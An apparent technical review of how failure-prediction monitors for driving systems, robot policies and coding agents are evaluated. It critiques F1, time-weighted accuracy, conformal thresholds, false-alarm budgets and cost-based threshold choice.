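The baseline has an F1 of 50.0 on the highway, where b is 1/3, and 85.7 at the intersection, where b is 3/4. EvoEye's scores at the 5% target are only 4.3 and 2.2 points higher, respectively.

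Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that this baseline is the best a monitor can do on F1 when its scores carry no information. Suppose a of the n drives end in a collision, a share of b = a/n, and the monitor raises an alarm in c drives chosen blindly. On average, c × b of its alarms are true, and its expected F1 is 2cb / (a + c). This value grows with c, so tuning such a monitor for F1 leads it to raise an alarm in all n drives.

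Counted by drive, the time-to-collision rule has the same F1 at the intersection as the baseline, which uses no sensors. Both score 85.7 because the rule raised an alarm in all 132 drives. It gave false alarms on only about 6% of safe frames, and its median warning came 1.1 seconds before the collision, so it probably responded to every close approach, whether or not the vehicles collided. On the highway, the autoencoder's F1 of 48.5 was worse than the baseline's because it raised an alarm in 74 of 75 drives and the one it missed was a collision.

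F1 also gives the wrong order for EvoEye's own thresholds at the intersection. With the stricter threshold, EvoEye detected 64 of 99 collisions and raised an alarm in only 4 of 33 safe drives. Its F1 was 76.6, nine points below the always-alarm baseline's. Few people would prefer the baseline for automatic braking. Youden's J, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, gives a more sensible order: 0.53 for the stricter threshold, 0.20 for the looser one and 0 for the baseline.

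On the highway, the results at the looser threshold provide little evidence that EvoEye can tell dangerous drives from safe ones. It caught all 25 collisions, which is an impressive recall, although a sample of that size is compatible with a true recall slightly below 90%. But only eight of the 75 drives had no alarm. All eight were safe, which would happen about 3% of the time if eight drives were picked at random. AUC-ROC is 0.632 by drive, compared with 0.774 by frame.

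Drives also differ in length, which can distort an AUC-ROC calculated over drives. The autoencoder's AUC-ROC on the highway is 0.262, far below chance, so the autoencoder usually gave safe drives higher scores than drives with a collision. One likely reason is that a collision cuts the drive short, so a safe drive has more frames in which a high score can occur by chance.

### Stray alarms and the rule of K frames

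Cheng, Briand and Xie warn that stray alarms can inflate recall when it is counted by drive. RSS detected three of the 25 highway collisions, but all its alarms fell on frames labelled safe, so its recall counted by frame was zero.

Studies of fault detection in sensor recordings have the same problem with point adjustment, which counts a whole faulty stretch as detected if the monitor flags any moment in it. *Self-Supervised Time-Series Anomaly Detection Using Learnable Data Augmentation* (2024) cites an earlier finding that random scores reached the highest adjusted F1 on most benchmark datasets and the lowest F1 without the adjustment. A stricter version gives credit only if the alarms cover a minimum percentage of the stretch. Because that percentage is arbitrary, *Detecting the Undetectable* (2026) calculates F1 for every value from 0 to 100 and reports the area under the curve.

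*EvoEye* instead requires K consecutive frames above the threshold. The results above are for K = 1, and the researchers repeated the count with K = 3.

| EvoEye, by drive | Collisions detected, K = 1 | Collisions detected, K = 3 | Safe drives with an alarm, K = 1 | Safe drives with an alarm, K = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, 5% target | 25 | 25 | 42 | 39 |
| Highway, 1% target | 21 | 16 | 30 | 19 |
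| Intersection, 5% target | 98 | 91 | 26 | 18 |
| Intersection, 1% target | 64 | 55 | 4 | 2 |

The researchers see the stable recall at the 5% target as a sign that EvoEye responds to real danger. But the false alarms on the highway are almost as stable, since 39 of the 42 safe drives still have one. Apollo's messages arrive at a nominal 20 frames per second, so three frames last only 0.15 seconds. The K = 3 rule removes flickers shorter than that, but most of EvoEye's false alarms on the highway last longer. At the intersection, the time-to-collision rule still raised an alarm in all 132 drives at K = 3.

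The rule also sets no limit on when the alarm must sound. Three consecutive frames at the start of a drive are enough to count a collision at the end as detected. A better rule would require an alarm within the three seconds before the collision. The paper doesn't report that number for EvoEye, but the frame results set a lower limit. EvoEye caught 607 positive frames on the highway, where each of the 25 collisions has about 50. Those 607 frames would fill about 12 warning windows, so at least roughly half of the collisions had an alarm inside the window.

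The order of the steps also matters. ThirdEye combined the frame scores before setting the threshold. EvoEye set the threshold on single frames and then applied the persistence rule, which lowers both recall and false alarms. To test whether persistence helps, an evaluator would have to lower the threshold at K = 3 until the number of safe drives with an alarm matched the number at K = 1, and then compare recall.

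### Alarms earlier than the window

EvoEye's median lead time over all 25 highway collisions is 4.2 seconds. At least 13 of the first alarms therefore came 4.2 seconds or more before impact. The warning window is three seconds long, so these alarms fell on frames labelled safe. Each is a false positive when counted by frame, but a detected collision when counted by drive and a timely warning in the lead-time results. At the intersection, the median is 2.8 seconds, so at least half of the first alarms fall inside the window.

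The paper isn't consistent about these early alarms. It dismisses the three highway detections by RSS because the alarms fell on frames labelled safe, but it describes EvoEye's warnings as timely and not excessively early. In one example, the retrained monitor raises an alarm about five seconds before a highway collision and the original raises none, which the paper presents as an improvement. Under the paper's own labels, the first two seconds of that alarm are false positives. EvoEye still differs from RSS because it also raised alarms on almost half of the frames inside the window, where RSS raised none.

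Research on predicting accidents from video takes a strict view of early alarms. In *Accident Anticipation via Temporal Occurrence Prediction* (2025), human annotators mark the moment when something abnormal first appears, and any earlier alarm counts as false because it has no causal connection to the accident. *Progressive Risk Estimation for Accident Anticipation* (2026) likewise argues that a reliable model's score should stay low until signs of danger are visible. EvoEye's results give some reason to treat early alarms this way. The monitor raised an alarm in 84% of the highway drives in which nothing happened, so many of the drives with a collision probably also had an early alarm by chance.

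However, the three-second limit is based on how much time an intervention needs, not on when the danger begins. An alarm four seconds before a crash is correct in any ordinary sense if another car starts to cut in at that moment. The collision-risk study allows for this by counting an episode as detected if the alarm comes up to three seconds before the episode starts.

Lengthening the warning window would improve EvoEye's results by frame but not by drive. Extending the highway window from 3 to 4.2 seconds would make about 20 more frames per collision positive, or 500 in total. If all of these frames already had an alarm, precision would rise from 21.7% to about 40%, and the false-positive rate would fall from 7.0% to 5.5%. The number of safe drives with an alarm would stay at 42, because no collision followed in any of them.

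With a simulator, an evaluator can settle most of these cases without choosing a window length. The settings for each highway drive include what triggers the cut-ins and how the other vehicles brake, so the evaluator can find when the dangerous manoeuvre began. An alarm after that moment is an early success, even at five seconds, and one before it is a stray alarm. The evaluator could also use these records to divide the 42 safe drives into near misses, where a warning may have been justified, and drives in which no other vehicle came close.

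## Robot policies: scoring accuracy and earliness together

A robot arm that stacks plates or folds cloth works in separate attempts, each of which has a time limit and ends as a success or a failure. Its policy, the neural network that turns camera images into movements, may go wrong long before the attempt ends. But a gripper that knocks a cup off-centre may still recover, or it may keep trying until time runs out, so evaluators often have no clear moment of failure from which to measure a warning window.

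Evaluators of robot policies count each attempt once, as *EvoEye* did for whole drives. Under this method, an alarm in the last second of a failed attempt counts as much as one near the start. Evaluators therefore measure earliness separately, as the time of the first alarm divided by the length of the attempt.

### Time-weighted accuracy

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) combines accuracy and earliness in one number and uses it to evaluate FIPER, a monitor with two scores. One score measures how unfamiliar the robot's observations are. The other measures how scattered the robot's possible next movements are, based on many samples from the policy. A policy that can pass an obstacle on the left or the right produces two tight clusters, which count as low uncertainty. FIPER raises an alarm only when both scores exceed their thresholds.

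Suppose a test has F failed and S successful attempts, and Q of the successful ones have no alarm. T is the time limit and tᵢ is the time of the first alarm in failed attempt i. Time-weighted accuracy is

(Σ(1 − tᵢ / T) + Q) / (F + S)

where the sum runs over the failures that the monitor caught. An alarm at the start of a failed attempt earns almost a full point, and one at the end earns nothing. If 90% of attempts succeed, though, a monitor that never raises an alarm scores 0.9. The balanced version prevents this by averaging the failures and successes separately:

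½ × (Σ(1 − tᵢ / T) / F + Q / S)

Römer and colleagues define both versions under the name "timestep-wise accuracy" and report the balanced one. In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) call the balanced version "balanced time-weighted accuracy" and make one change, dividing each alarm time by the length of that attempt instead of by the time limit. The two scores are equal when failed attempts run to the limit. In FIPER's block-sorting task, however, an attempt ends early if a block falls off the table. With a limit of 75 steps, an alarm at step 30 of an attempt that ends at step 40 scores 0.60 under Römer and colleagues' definition and 0.25 under *ReAP*'s.

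From here on, time-weighted accuracy means the balanced version. It can also be written as

½ × (TPR × (1 − average alarm time) + 1 − FPR)

with the average taken over the caught failures. The table applies this formula to invented monitors in attempts of 100 steps.

| Monitor | Failures caught | Average first alarm | Successes with an alarm | Balanced accuracy | Time-weighted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
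| Early | 90% | step 20 | 40% | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Late | 90% | step 50 | 10% | 0.90 | 0.675 |
| Later still | 90% | step 60 | 10% | 0.90 | 0.63 |

Both late monitors score much higher than the early one on balanced accuracy, which is the average of the true-positive and true-negative rates and doesn't account for timing. On time-weighted accuracy, a late monitor scores slightly higher than the early one if its average alarm comes before about step 53, and lower otherwise.

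The formula fixes the trade-off between earliness and false alarms. For a monitor that catches every failure, moving all alarms earlier by 10% of the time limit counts as much as cutting the false-positive rate by 10 percentage points. Few operators would choose exactly that trade-off. Römer and colleagues point out that a robot assisting in surgery may need early warnings even if that means more false alarms, while in a warehouse a misplaced object does little harm and a person has to check every alarm.

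The baseline for time-weighted accuracy is 0.5, which is the score of a monitor that never raises an alarm and of one that raises an alarm at the first step of every attempt. A monitor that identifies every failure without false alarms, but only at the last step, also scores 0.5. In FIPER's chair-pushing task, a method based on clusters of familiar observations raised an alarm immediately in every attempt and scored 0.50. FIPER averaged 0.65 over five tasks, compared with 0.60 for the best earlier method. It caught 92% of failures, on average 30% of the way to the time limit, and raised false alarms in 35% of successful attempts.

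### SAFE: fewer failures caught, a higher score

SAFE, a monitor from 2025, is a common baseline in this field. It is a small network, trained on labelled successes and failures, that computes a failure score from the policy's internal activations. Liu and colleagues compared it with their own monitor, ReAP, which combines a detector that assesses the current camera image with a predictor that estimates the situation after the policy's next movements. ReAP raises an alarm if either part does.

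The original SAFE labels every moment of a failed attempt as a failure. Liu and colleagues also trained it with labels that rise steadily from 0 at the start of a failed attempt to 1 at the end. They tested both versions with the OpenVLA policy on LIBERO-10, a set of ten long household tasks in simulation.

They count every missed failure as a detection time of 1, so the false-positive rate can be calculated from their other figures as 2 minus the detection time minus twice the time-weighted accuracy. The table gives these calculated rates, averaged over five threshold settings.

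| Monitor | Failures caught | Successes with an alarm | Average first alarm, as a share of the attempt | Balanced accuracy | Time-weighted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE, original labels | 67% | 8% | 89% | 0.797 | 0.498 |
| SAFE, rising labels | 49% | 12% | 27% | 0.687 | 0.622 |
| FIPER | 68% | 7% | 73% | 0.808 | 0.559 |
| ReAP | 81% | 27% | 17% | 0.770 | 0.701 |

With the original labels, SAFE caught two-thirds of the failures, but its time-weighted accuracy was slightly lower than that of a monitor that never raises an alarm. With rising labels, its time-weighted accuracy was 0.124 higher because its alarms came much earlier, even though it caught fewer failures and raised more false alarms.

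That low score is defensible if the alarm is meant to rescue the attempt, since an alarm 89% of the way through leaves very little time. But if the alarm is only meant to prompt a worker to check the result, the original SAFE is the better version. The choice of labels also affects the comparison with ReAP. Liu and colleagues use the rising labels for SAFE in their main results, which favors SAFE on time-weighted accuracy, their primary measure. On balanced accuracy, the original SAFE would have beaten ReAP by 0.797 to 0.770.

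To find out how early the alarms were, Liu and colleagues had a vision-language model estimate when each failed attempt began to go wrong. They gave it images taken every 25 frames, then every three frames around its first estimate. On average, ReAP's alarms came before this moment by 8% of the attempt's length, or about 43 of 535 frames. SAFE's alarms, with rising labels, came 5% after it, and FIPER's 49% after.

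These averages cover only the failures that each monitor caught. A second version of SAFE warned earlier than ReAP, by 10% of the attempt, but it caught only 12 of 75 failures. As with EvoEye, some of ReAP's early alarms may be luck, since ReAP raised alarms in 27% of successful attempts. *RESCUE* directly tests whether an alarm that early can still save the task.

### Failed attempts last longer

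A successful attempt usually ends as soon as the robot finishes, while a failed one often runs to the time limit, so elapsed time alone can be used to detect failures. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026) tested this on LIBERO-Spatial, another set of simulated tasks. Elapsed time flagged every failure, with false alarms in only 10.1% of successful attempts.

Time-weighted accuracy reduces the clock's score but doesn't remove its advantage. Suppose 90% of successful attempts finish within 40% of the time limit and every failed attempt runs to the end. A clock that raises an alarm at the 40% mark scores ½ × (0.6 + 0.9) = 0.75, higher than both FIPER's average and ReAP's result with OpenVLA. Neither study lists a clock among its baselines. Jadhav and colleagues avoid the problem by using only the part of each attempt up to the length of the task's shortest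 success, so elapsed time ranks failures no better than chance.

A score that accumulates over an attempt partly measures how long the attempt has lasted. STAC, an earlier monitor, adds up its scores from the start, so long attempts reach high totals. Römer and colleagues found that this accumulation could raise accuracy but delayed the alarms considerably, mainly because it distinguished failed attempts by their length.

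The FIPER paper recommends adding up the scores over a sliding window of recent steps. Using only the current step caused false alarms in most of the attempts that succeeded, because a single odd observation was enough to set one off. Longer windows improved accuracy but usually delayed detection. The best length varied widely between methods, from one step (no window) for FIPER's novelty score alone to 15 for STAC and 45 for FIPER's uncertainty score alone.

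For each method, Römer and colleagues picked the window length and type of threshold with the highest time-weighted accuracy over all five test tasks, then reported the results on the same tasks. They describe no separate attempts used for this choice. Every method had this advantage, so the comparison between methods is more reliable than the scores themselves, but the advantage may not have been equal. FIPER has two windows, with reported lengths of 25 and 50 steps. Each window could be 1 to 50 steps long, which allowed up to 2,500 combinations for FIPER, compared with 50 lengths for a method with one window.

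FIPER's chosen windows are also longer than some of the tasks. No chair-pushing attempt lasted more than 22 steps, so both windows always covered the whole attempt so far. The 50-step window did the same in a task limited to 38 steps. In these cases FIPER added up its scores from the start, as STAC does, so the results are not evidence for a sliding window. FIPER's threshold does correct for part of the clock effect, because FIPER compares the total at each step with the totals of successful attempts at the same step.

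### A threshold from successful attempts

FIPER and SAFE both use conformal prediction, a way to set a threshold with a guaranteed limit on false alarms. It needs only successful attempts, and it makes no assumption about the shape of the score distribution, unlike SelfOracle's fitted Gamma curve. The simplest version has four steps:

1. Record n successful attempts with the monitor running.
2. Note the highest score in each attempt.
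3. Sort these n scores from lowest to highest.
4. For a false-alarm level α, calculate k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up, and use the kth score as the threshold.

With 50 attempts and a level of 10%, k is 45.9 rounded up, so the threshold is the 46th score. The monitor raises an alarm when its score exceeds this threshold.

The guarantee follows from how the scores rank. If a new successful attempt is of the same kind as the n recorded ones, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined order. It exceeds the kth recorded score only if it takes one of the top n + 1 − k places. With 50 recorded attempts and k = 46, the probability is 5/51, or 9.8%. Ties can only lower it.

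The same argument gives the minimum number of attempts for each level. The strictest threshold is the highest recorded score, and a new successful attempt exceeds it with probability 1 / (n + 1). This is 10% with nine attempts and 11% with eight, so a 10% level needs at least nine. A 5% level needs at least 19 and a 1% level at least 99. With fewer, k is larger than n and no recorded score is high enough to use.

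These minimums are low because the guarantee is an average over the sets of attempts that the evaluator might have recorded. For any one set, the true false-positive rate may be higher than the chosen level. With nine attempts, it exceeds 10% for 39% of sets and 20% for 13% of sets. The rule by Tong and colleagues limits the chance that the true rate exceeds the chosen level, so it needs 59 attempts for a 5% level instead of 19.

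The conformal guarantee also depends on future successful attempts resembling the recorded ones. If the lighting, the objects or the policy change, scores may rise even when the robot succeeds, and the guarantee no longer applies. Like any false-alarm budget, it doesn't ensure that the predictor catches a particular share of failures.

### Guaranteed levels and measured rates

FIPER's main results use a threshold that has no such guarantee. Römer and colleagues set the threshold at each step by adding a multiple of the standard deviation to the average score of the successful attempts. This limits false alarms per step rather than per attempt, a difference like the one between EvoEye's per-frame and per-drive rates. They averaged their results over target levels from 1% to 10%, but the measured false-positive rate averaged 35%.

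Römer and colleagues also tested FIPER with the conformal threshold. Its false-positive rate was 13%, still more than double the average target of 5.5%, and it caught 59% of failures instead of 91%. They attribute the excess to the test attempts, many of which involved objects or positions not in the recorded attempts. They also used the same successful attempts to train the novelty score and set the threshold, which tends to make the threshold too low.

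The two tasks on real robots had only ten successful attempts for calibration. By the formula above, ten attempts are enough for the 10% level but not for any of the nine stricter levels in the average. The paper's main text describes an ordinary quantile of the recorded scores, which can always be computed but carries no guarantee at those stricter levels.

A monitor's false-alarm rate also depends on how it combines two scores. If each score alone has a false-alarm rate of at most α, FIPER's rule, which requires both scores to raise an alarm, cannot exceed α, while ReAP's rule, which requires only one, can reach 2α. In one run with a target of 15% for each part, ReAP's detector raised false alarms in 14 of 75 successful OpenVLA attempts and its predictor in 13. At least one of them did so in 21 attempts (28%), and both did in six (8%). Requiring both would also have cut the failures caught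 from 62 to 41 out of 75. Liu and colleagues state that they set their thresholds to target the chosen level, with no guarantee for small samples.

### False alarms when conditions change

Jadhav and colleagues tested a monitor that keeps learning after deployment, when the conditions no longer match the calibration data. Their method, SFF, starts with an ordinary monitor trained in advance and refits the network's last layer after each attempt, using only whether the attempt succeeded. They compared SFF with SAFE and with the same monitor left unchanged, which they call the frozen monitor.

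SFF also moves its threshold, but only after successful attempts, because only those can contain a false alarm. Scores run from 0 to 1. With a target of 10%, the threshold rises by 0.045 after a success with an alarm and falls by 0.005 after a success without one, so one false alarm in ten successes leaves it unchanged. Because the threshold can't move far outside the range of the scores, the number of false alarms can never exceed 10% of the successes by more than 21. After 1,000 successes, the excess is at most about two percentage points, but this limit still allows a long run of false alarms in a short period.

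In simulation, Jadhav and colleagues changed the lighting, object colours, camera position or robot wear without signalling the change to the monitor. Its false-positive rate was between 8.2% and 8.9% across six sets of tasks, compared with 8.2% to 23.2% for SAFE's fixed threshold. The steadier rate seems to come mostly from the moving threshold rather than the learning, because the frozen monitor with the same threshold rule also stayed close to 10%.

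When the lighting and the objects changed together, which the paper calls compound drift, SFF's false-positive rate rose to between 0.19 and 0.37. The frozen monitor's was between 0.14 and 0.28, so learning made the problem worse. One cause is a shortage of successes. In one set of tasks, the robot failed in 77% of attempts, which leaves about 14 successes in a block of 60. The threshold therefore had few chances to adjust, and the limit of 21 extra false alarms gave no protection because it was higher than the number of successes. A second likely cause is that SFF learned from the many failures to give high scores to every attempt in the new conditions, including those that succeeded.

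These few successes also have little effect on the overall rate, so the rate in the conditions where the robot fails most often can be much higher than the average of 0.08 to 0.09.

Adjusting the threshold after every attempt, including failed ones, would not help. When Jadhav and colleagues did this, the false-positive rate fell to 0.005, but the monitor flagged only 29% of failures instead of 94%. This rule limits alarms to 10% of all attempts, so the monitor will miss some failures whenever more than 10% of attempts fail.

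SFF also raised its alarms earlier. On LIBERO-10, it raised an alarm in 48% of failing attempts before the task's shortest successful attempt would have ended, compared with 39% for the frozen monitor. Its rate of early false alarms was also lower, at 7.3% compared with 9.0%. Jadhav and colleagues label this result exploratory because they planned the analysis after seeing their main results. SFF had flagged about 80% of failures by the end of the attempt, so many of its alarms came after a fast attempt would have finished.

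The evidence that SFF ranks attempts better is mixed. On LIBERO-10, its AUC-ROC within each task was 0.736, compared with 0.707 for the frozen monitor, but SAFE reached 0.739 without learning anything after deployment. In recordings of real robot arms, the task or the policy changed without notice. After the change, SFF's AUC-ROC averaged 0.656 over four policies, compared with 0.536 for the frozen monitor. Before the change, SFF was the weakest of the three, at 0.56, compared with 0.62 for the frozen monitor and 0.68 for SAFE.

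Jadhav and colleagues reported no false-alarm rate for the real recordings because they set the threshold at a 50% false-alarm level, and results at that level can't show whether a 10% target would hold. Each test began with 15 attempts, ten to train the monitor and five to set its threshold. Even if all five had succeeded, the strictest level available would have been one in six, or 17%. The 50% level needs only one success.

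SFF's threshold can rise only when an attempt with an alarm goes on to succeed. If the robot stops at every alarm, nobody learns whether the attempt would have succeeded, so false alarms can no longer raise the threshold. Jadhav and colleagues simulated stopping at half of the alarms and found little effect on the ranking of attempts. But they hid the outcomes only from the part of SFF that computes the score, so the test doesn't show how stopping would affect the false-alarm rate.

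## Software agents: recall within a false-alarm budget

A software agent is a language model that works through a task step by step. A coding agent reads files, runs commands and edits code to fix a reported bug, and a customer-service agent might look up a booking and change the flight. As with a robot's attempt, each run ends in success or failure, but researchers count time in steps. A monitor reads the steps so far and stops the run if failure looks likely. Stopping early saves the computing the remaining steps would have used, but a false alarm discards a run that would have succeeded.

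### Fail-Fast at five budgets

In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor called Fail-Fast on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source projects, with tests that check each fix. The agent has at most 100 steps per run. Fail-Fast is a small language model that reads the issue, the agent's last eight steps (including its written reasoning, its commands and their output) and the latest step that changed the code. It uses no data from inside the agent's model.

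The researchers ran the agent 11 times on each issue and trained the monitor on 350 of the issues. They trained it to predict the final outcome and the agent's progress, measured as the share of the issue's failing tests that passed after each edit. The monitor scores each step by combining the predicted outcome, the estimated progress and the share of the 100 steps already used. After step 20, the monitor stops the run once enough steps have scored above the threshold, either in total or in a row.

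The false-positive rate here is the share of successful runs that the monitor stops. For each false-alarm budget, the researchers searched thousands of combinations of thresholds and step counts and kept the one with the highest recall. The table gives their results for an agent based on the model Qwen3.6-27B, which ran five times on each of 100 issues that were not in the monitor's training data. Of these 500 runs, 333 succeeded and 167 failed. The counts and F1 scores follow from the published percentages.

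| False-alarm budget | Failures caught | Successes stopped | Recall | Recall from step count alone | Tokens saved | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51 | 16 | 30.5% | 19.8% | 20.4% | 0.44 |
| 10% | 76 | 33 | 45.5% | 29.9% | 28.0% | 0.55 |
| 15% | 97 | 49 | 58.1% | 40.7% | 37.5% | 0.62 |
| 20% | 105 | 65 | 62.9% | 46.1% | 44.9% | 0.62 |
| 25% | 114 | 80 | 68.3% | 50.9% | 49.0% | 0.63 |

The number of tokens, the pieces of text that a language model processes, indicates how much computing a run uses. The saving includes tokens from runs that would have succeeded if the monitor had not stopped them.

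At budgets of 5%, 10% and 15%, the number of successes stopped is exactly the largest whole number allowed, which is a surprisingly close match. The paper's introduction describes thresholds set on validation data, but according to its method section, the researchers fitted them to predictions for the evaluation runs. They report nearly identical results when they chose the settings on some issues and tested them on others. Even so, an operator with new issues should expect to miss the target by more than this, as *EvoEye* did on the highway.

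Step count serves here as the clock baseline that the FIPER and ReAP studies lacked, and Fail-Fast catches more failures than step count at every budget. But with a weaker agent, based on Qwen3.5-9B, both methods caught 34.7% of failures at the 5% budget, so comparing recall alone would have missed part of Fail-Fast's advantage. Fail-Fast stopped runs earlier and saved 15.7% of tokens, compared with 10.9% for step count.

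Some papers instead state the budget as the share of successful runs that the monitor must not stop. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sets this "recall" target at 90%, which is equivalent to a false-alarm budget of 10%.

### Hard issues or bad runs

Much of Fail-Fast's recall may come from recognising hard issues. When Wang and colleagues removed the agent's recent steps from the monitor's input, it still caught 44.9% of failures at the 15% false-alarm budget, compared with 58.1% for the full monitor.

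Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*, adapted the Fail-Fast monitor and tested it on 32,406 runs by other coding agents, after the first 20,000 tokens of each run. When they compared successful and failed runs on the same issue, its AUC-ROC was 0.50, no better than chance. The adapted version scored each run at one early point, whereas Fail-Fast monitors the run continuously, so this result doesn't refute those of Wang and colleagues. But if a monitor detects only which issues are hard, an operator would do better to skip those issues before using any tokens on them.

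According to *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, stopping runs early is worthwhile only when the AUC-ROC within a task reaches roughly 0.84 to 0.93. Early monitors in that study scored 0.50 to 0.55. Better evidence tends to come late in a run. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), a language model that monitored a web-research agent had an AUC-ROC of 0.680 halfway through the run and 0.806 at the end. It is also impossible to identify the halfway point during a run, because the run's total length is not yet known.

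### An F1 of 0.904 and a lift of 1.02

An operator who wants to save computing without losing many solved issues can choose a tolerable loss and find the corresponding recall in the table above. F1 is a poor guide to this choice. It is highest at the 25% budget, where the monitor stops 80 successful runs to catch 114 failures. At the 5% budget, F1 is 0.44, below the 0.50 of the always-alarm baseline, which would stop every run and leave no issues solved.

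F1 favours loose thresholds because added alarms raise it whenever the fraction of them that are true is more than half the current F1. At an F1 of 0.62, more than 31% of the added alarms must be true for F1 to rise. Moving from the 15% budget to the 25% budget adds 48 alarms, of which 17 (35%) are true, so F1 rises even though most of the added alarms are false.

The problem is worse when most runs fail. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) sorts an agent's messages into types of activity, such as searching or editing, and maps which type follows which. The monitor follows a run through this map and raises an alarm when the run's cycle rate, a measure of looping, is too high. A two-rule version also uses the number of different activities the agent has tried.

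They tested it on 400 runs by SWE-agent, a coding agent, of which about 337 failed and 63 succeeded. The last two columns below are calculated from the published precision, recall and failure rate.

| Alarm rule | Precision | Recall | F1 | Lift | Successes stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two rules | 85.9% | 95.5% | 0.904 | 1.02 | 53 of 63 |
| Cycle rate above 0.750 | 86.4% | 85.2% | 0.858 | 1.03 | 45 of 63 |
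| Cycle rate above 0.842 | 90.5% | 65.3% | 0.759 | 1.07 | 23 of 63 |
| Cycle rate above 0.917 | 95.6% | 38.9% | 0.553 | 1.13 | 6 of 63 |
| Cycle rate above 0.957 | 100% | 11.3% | 0.203 | 1.19 | 0 of 63 |
| Always alarm | 84.3% | 100% | 0.914 | 1.00 | 63 of 63 |

Lift is precision divided by the failure rate. For the two-rule monitor, this gives 85.9 / 84.3 = 1.02, which matches the published value. Alarms raised at random would have a lift of 1. A lift of 1.02 means a run with an alarm was only 2% more likely to fail than an average run. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the high failure rate dominates F1 and that flagging every run would score higher than their monitor.

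The maximum possible lift depends on the failure rate, so lifts from different datasets aren't directly comparable. With 84.3% of runs failing, even perfect precision gives a lift of only 1.19. The problem is clearer from the false-positive rate of the two-rule monitor, which stopped 84% of the runs that would have succeeded.

In a simulated airline's customer service, where about 60% of runs failed, the monitor had a lower F1 (0.776) but distinguished failures from successes much better. It caught 79% of failures and stopped about 38% of successful runs, a difference of 42 percentage points, compared with 11 for the two-rule monitor on SWE-agent. On SWE-smith, another coding dataset, it had 100% recall and a lift of 1.00, so it raised an alarm in every run. The paper lists 83% of the remaining computation on SWE-smith as saved.

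Cho and colleagues recommend the threshold with 100% precision for automatic resets, where false alarms are harmful, and the one with 86.4% precision for alerting a person. The 100% figure is based on 38 alarms, with no false alarms in 63 successful runs, so the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 4.6%. The looser threshold would alert a person on 83% of all runs, which leaves little reason to have a monitor.

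### A threshold from two costs

If an operator can put a price on each error, the best threshold is the one with the lowest expected cost:

cost = missed failures × cost of a miss + false alarms × cost of a false alarm

When an agent stops at an alarm, a miss wastes the computing used by the rest of the failed run. A false alarm loses an issue the agent would have solved, but saves the computing left in that run. The next table applies the formula to Fail-Fast's 500 runs. A miss counts as a loss of one unit, and the columns show three assumed losses for a false alarm. For simplicity, every caught failure counts as saving the same amount of computing, although a late alarm saves less.

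| Setting | Misses | False alarms | Total if a false alarm costs 1 | Total if it costs 2 | Total if it costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 167 | 0 | 167 | 167 | **167** |
| 5% budget | 116 | 16 | 132 | **148** | 196 |
| 10% budget | 91 | 33 | 124 | 157 | 256 |
| 15% budget | 70 | 49 | **119** | 168 | 315 |
| 20% budget | 62 | 65 | 127 | 192 | 387 |
| 25% budget | 53 | 80 | 133 | 213 | 453 |

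When false alarms and missed failures are weighted equally, the 15% budget is best, even though the 25% budget has the highest F1. As false alarms are weighted more heavily, the best setting becomes the 5% budget and then no monitor.

Loosening the threshold is worthwhile as long as the share of true alarms among the added ones is more than

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

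If a false alarm does twice as much harm as a true alarm does good, at least two-thirds of any added alarms must be true for them to be worthwhile. At the 5% budget, 76% of the 67 alarms are true, so the monitor is worth using. Raising the budget to 10% adds 42 alarms, of which 60% are true, so the increase isn't worthwhile.

A solved issue is often worth far more than the tokens in one run, which favors a very strict threshold. A looser threshold suits an operator with a long backlog and a fixed supply of computing, because each failing run that the monitor misses uses tokens that could have gone toward solving another issue. At the 25% false-alarm budget, Fail-Fast halves the tokens used and leaves 253 issues solved out of 500 runs. If the operator used the saved tokens on new issues of the same kind, it would solve about 496 issues in total, compared with 333 without a monitor.

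An operator deciding whether to stop runs early needs to know how many tokens this saves and how much it lowers the success rate. *BAGEN* (2026) reports both for a rule that stops a run when the agent estimates that it can't finish. Across several models, the rule saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

### Restarts make a false alarm cheaper

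Stopping a run does less harm if the agent gets another try. Wang and colleagues compared two kinds of restart. In a cold restart, the agent begins again with nothing from the stopped run. With RestartSmart, it begins a new conversation but can inspect and apply the stopped run's code edits. These edits are switched off at first, and the agent is told that they may be wrong.

At the 25% budget, the monitor stopped 194 runs by the Qwen3.6-27B agent, and the two methods had very different results:

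| | Failures turned into successes | Successes lost | Share of runs that solved the issue | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | – | 66.6% | – |
| Cold restart | 23 of 114 | 22 of 80 | 66.8% | 18.2% |
| RestartSmart | 33 of 114 | 7 of 80 | 71.8% | 43.8% |

Cold restarts gained almost nothing because the monitor's precision, 59%, was barely above the break-even point. Cold restarts lost an average of 22/80 of a solved issue per false alarm and gained 23/114 per correct alarm, so they break even when about 58% of alarms are true. With RestartSmart, the break-even point is only 23%, so a much looser threshold becomes worthwhile.

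At the 10% budget, RestartSmart raised the share of issues solved by 3.2 percentage points and used 30.3% more tokens. Each additional solved issue took as many tokens as about 9.5 ordinary runs at the 10% budget and 8.4 at the 25% budget. By these figures the 25% budget is more compute-efficient, although Wang and colleagues describe the 10% budget that way.

It is less certain how much of the gain comes from the monitor's choice of runs. If the rates in the table held for all 500 runs, restarting every run would gain 48 issues and lose 29, a net gain of 19 compared with 26 for the monitored runs. Restarting randomly chosen runs with their old edits would show how much the choice matters.

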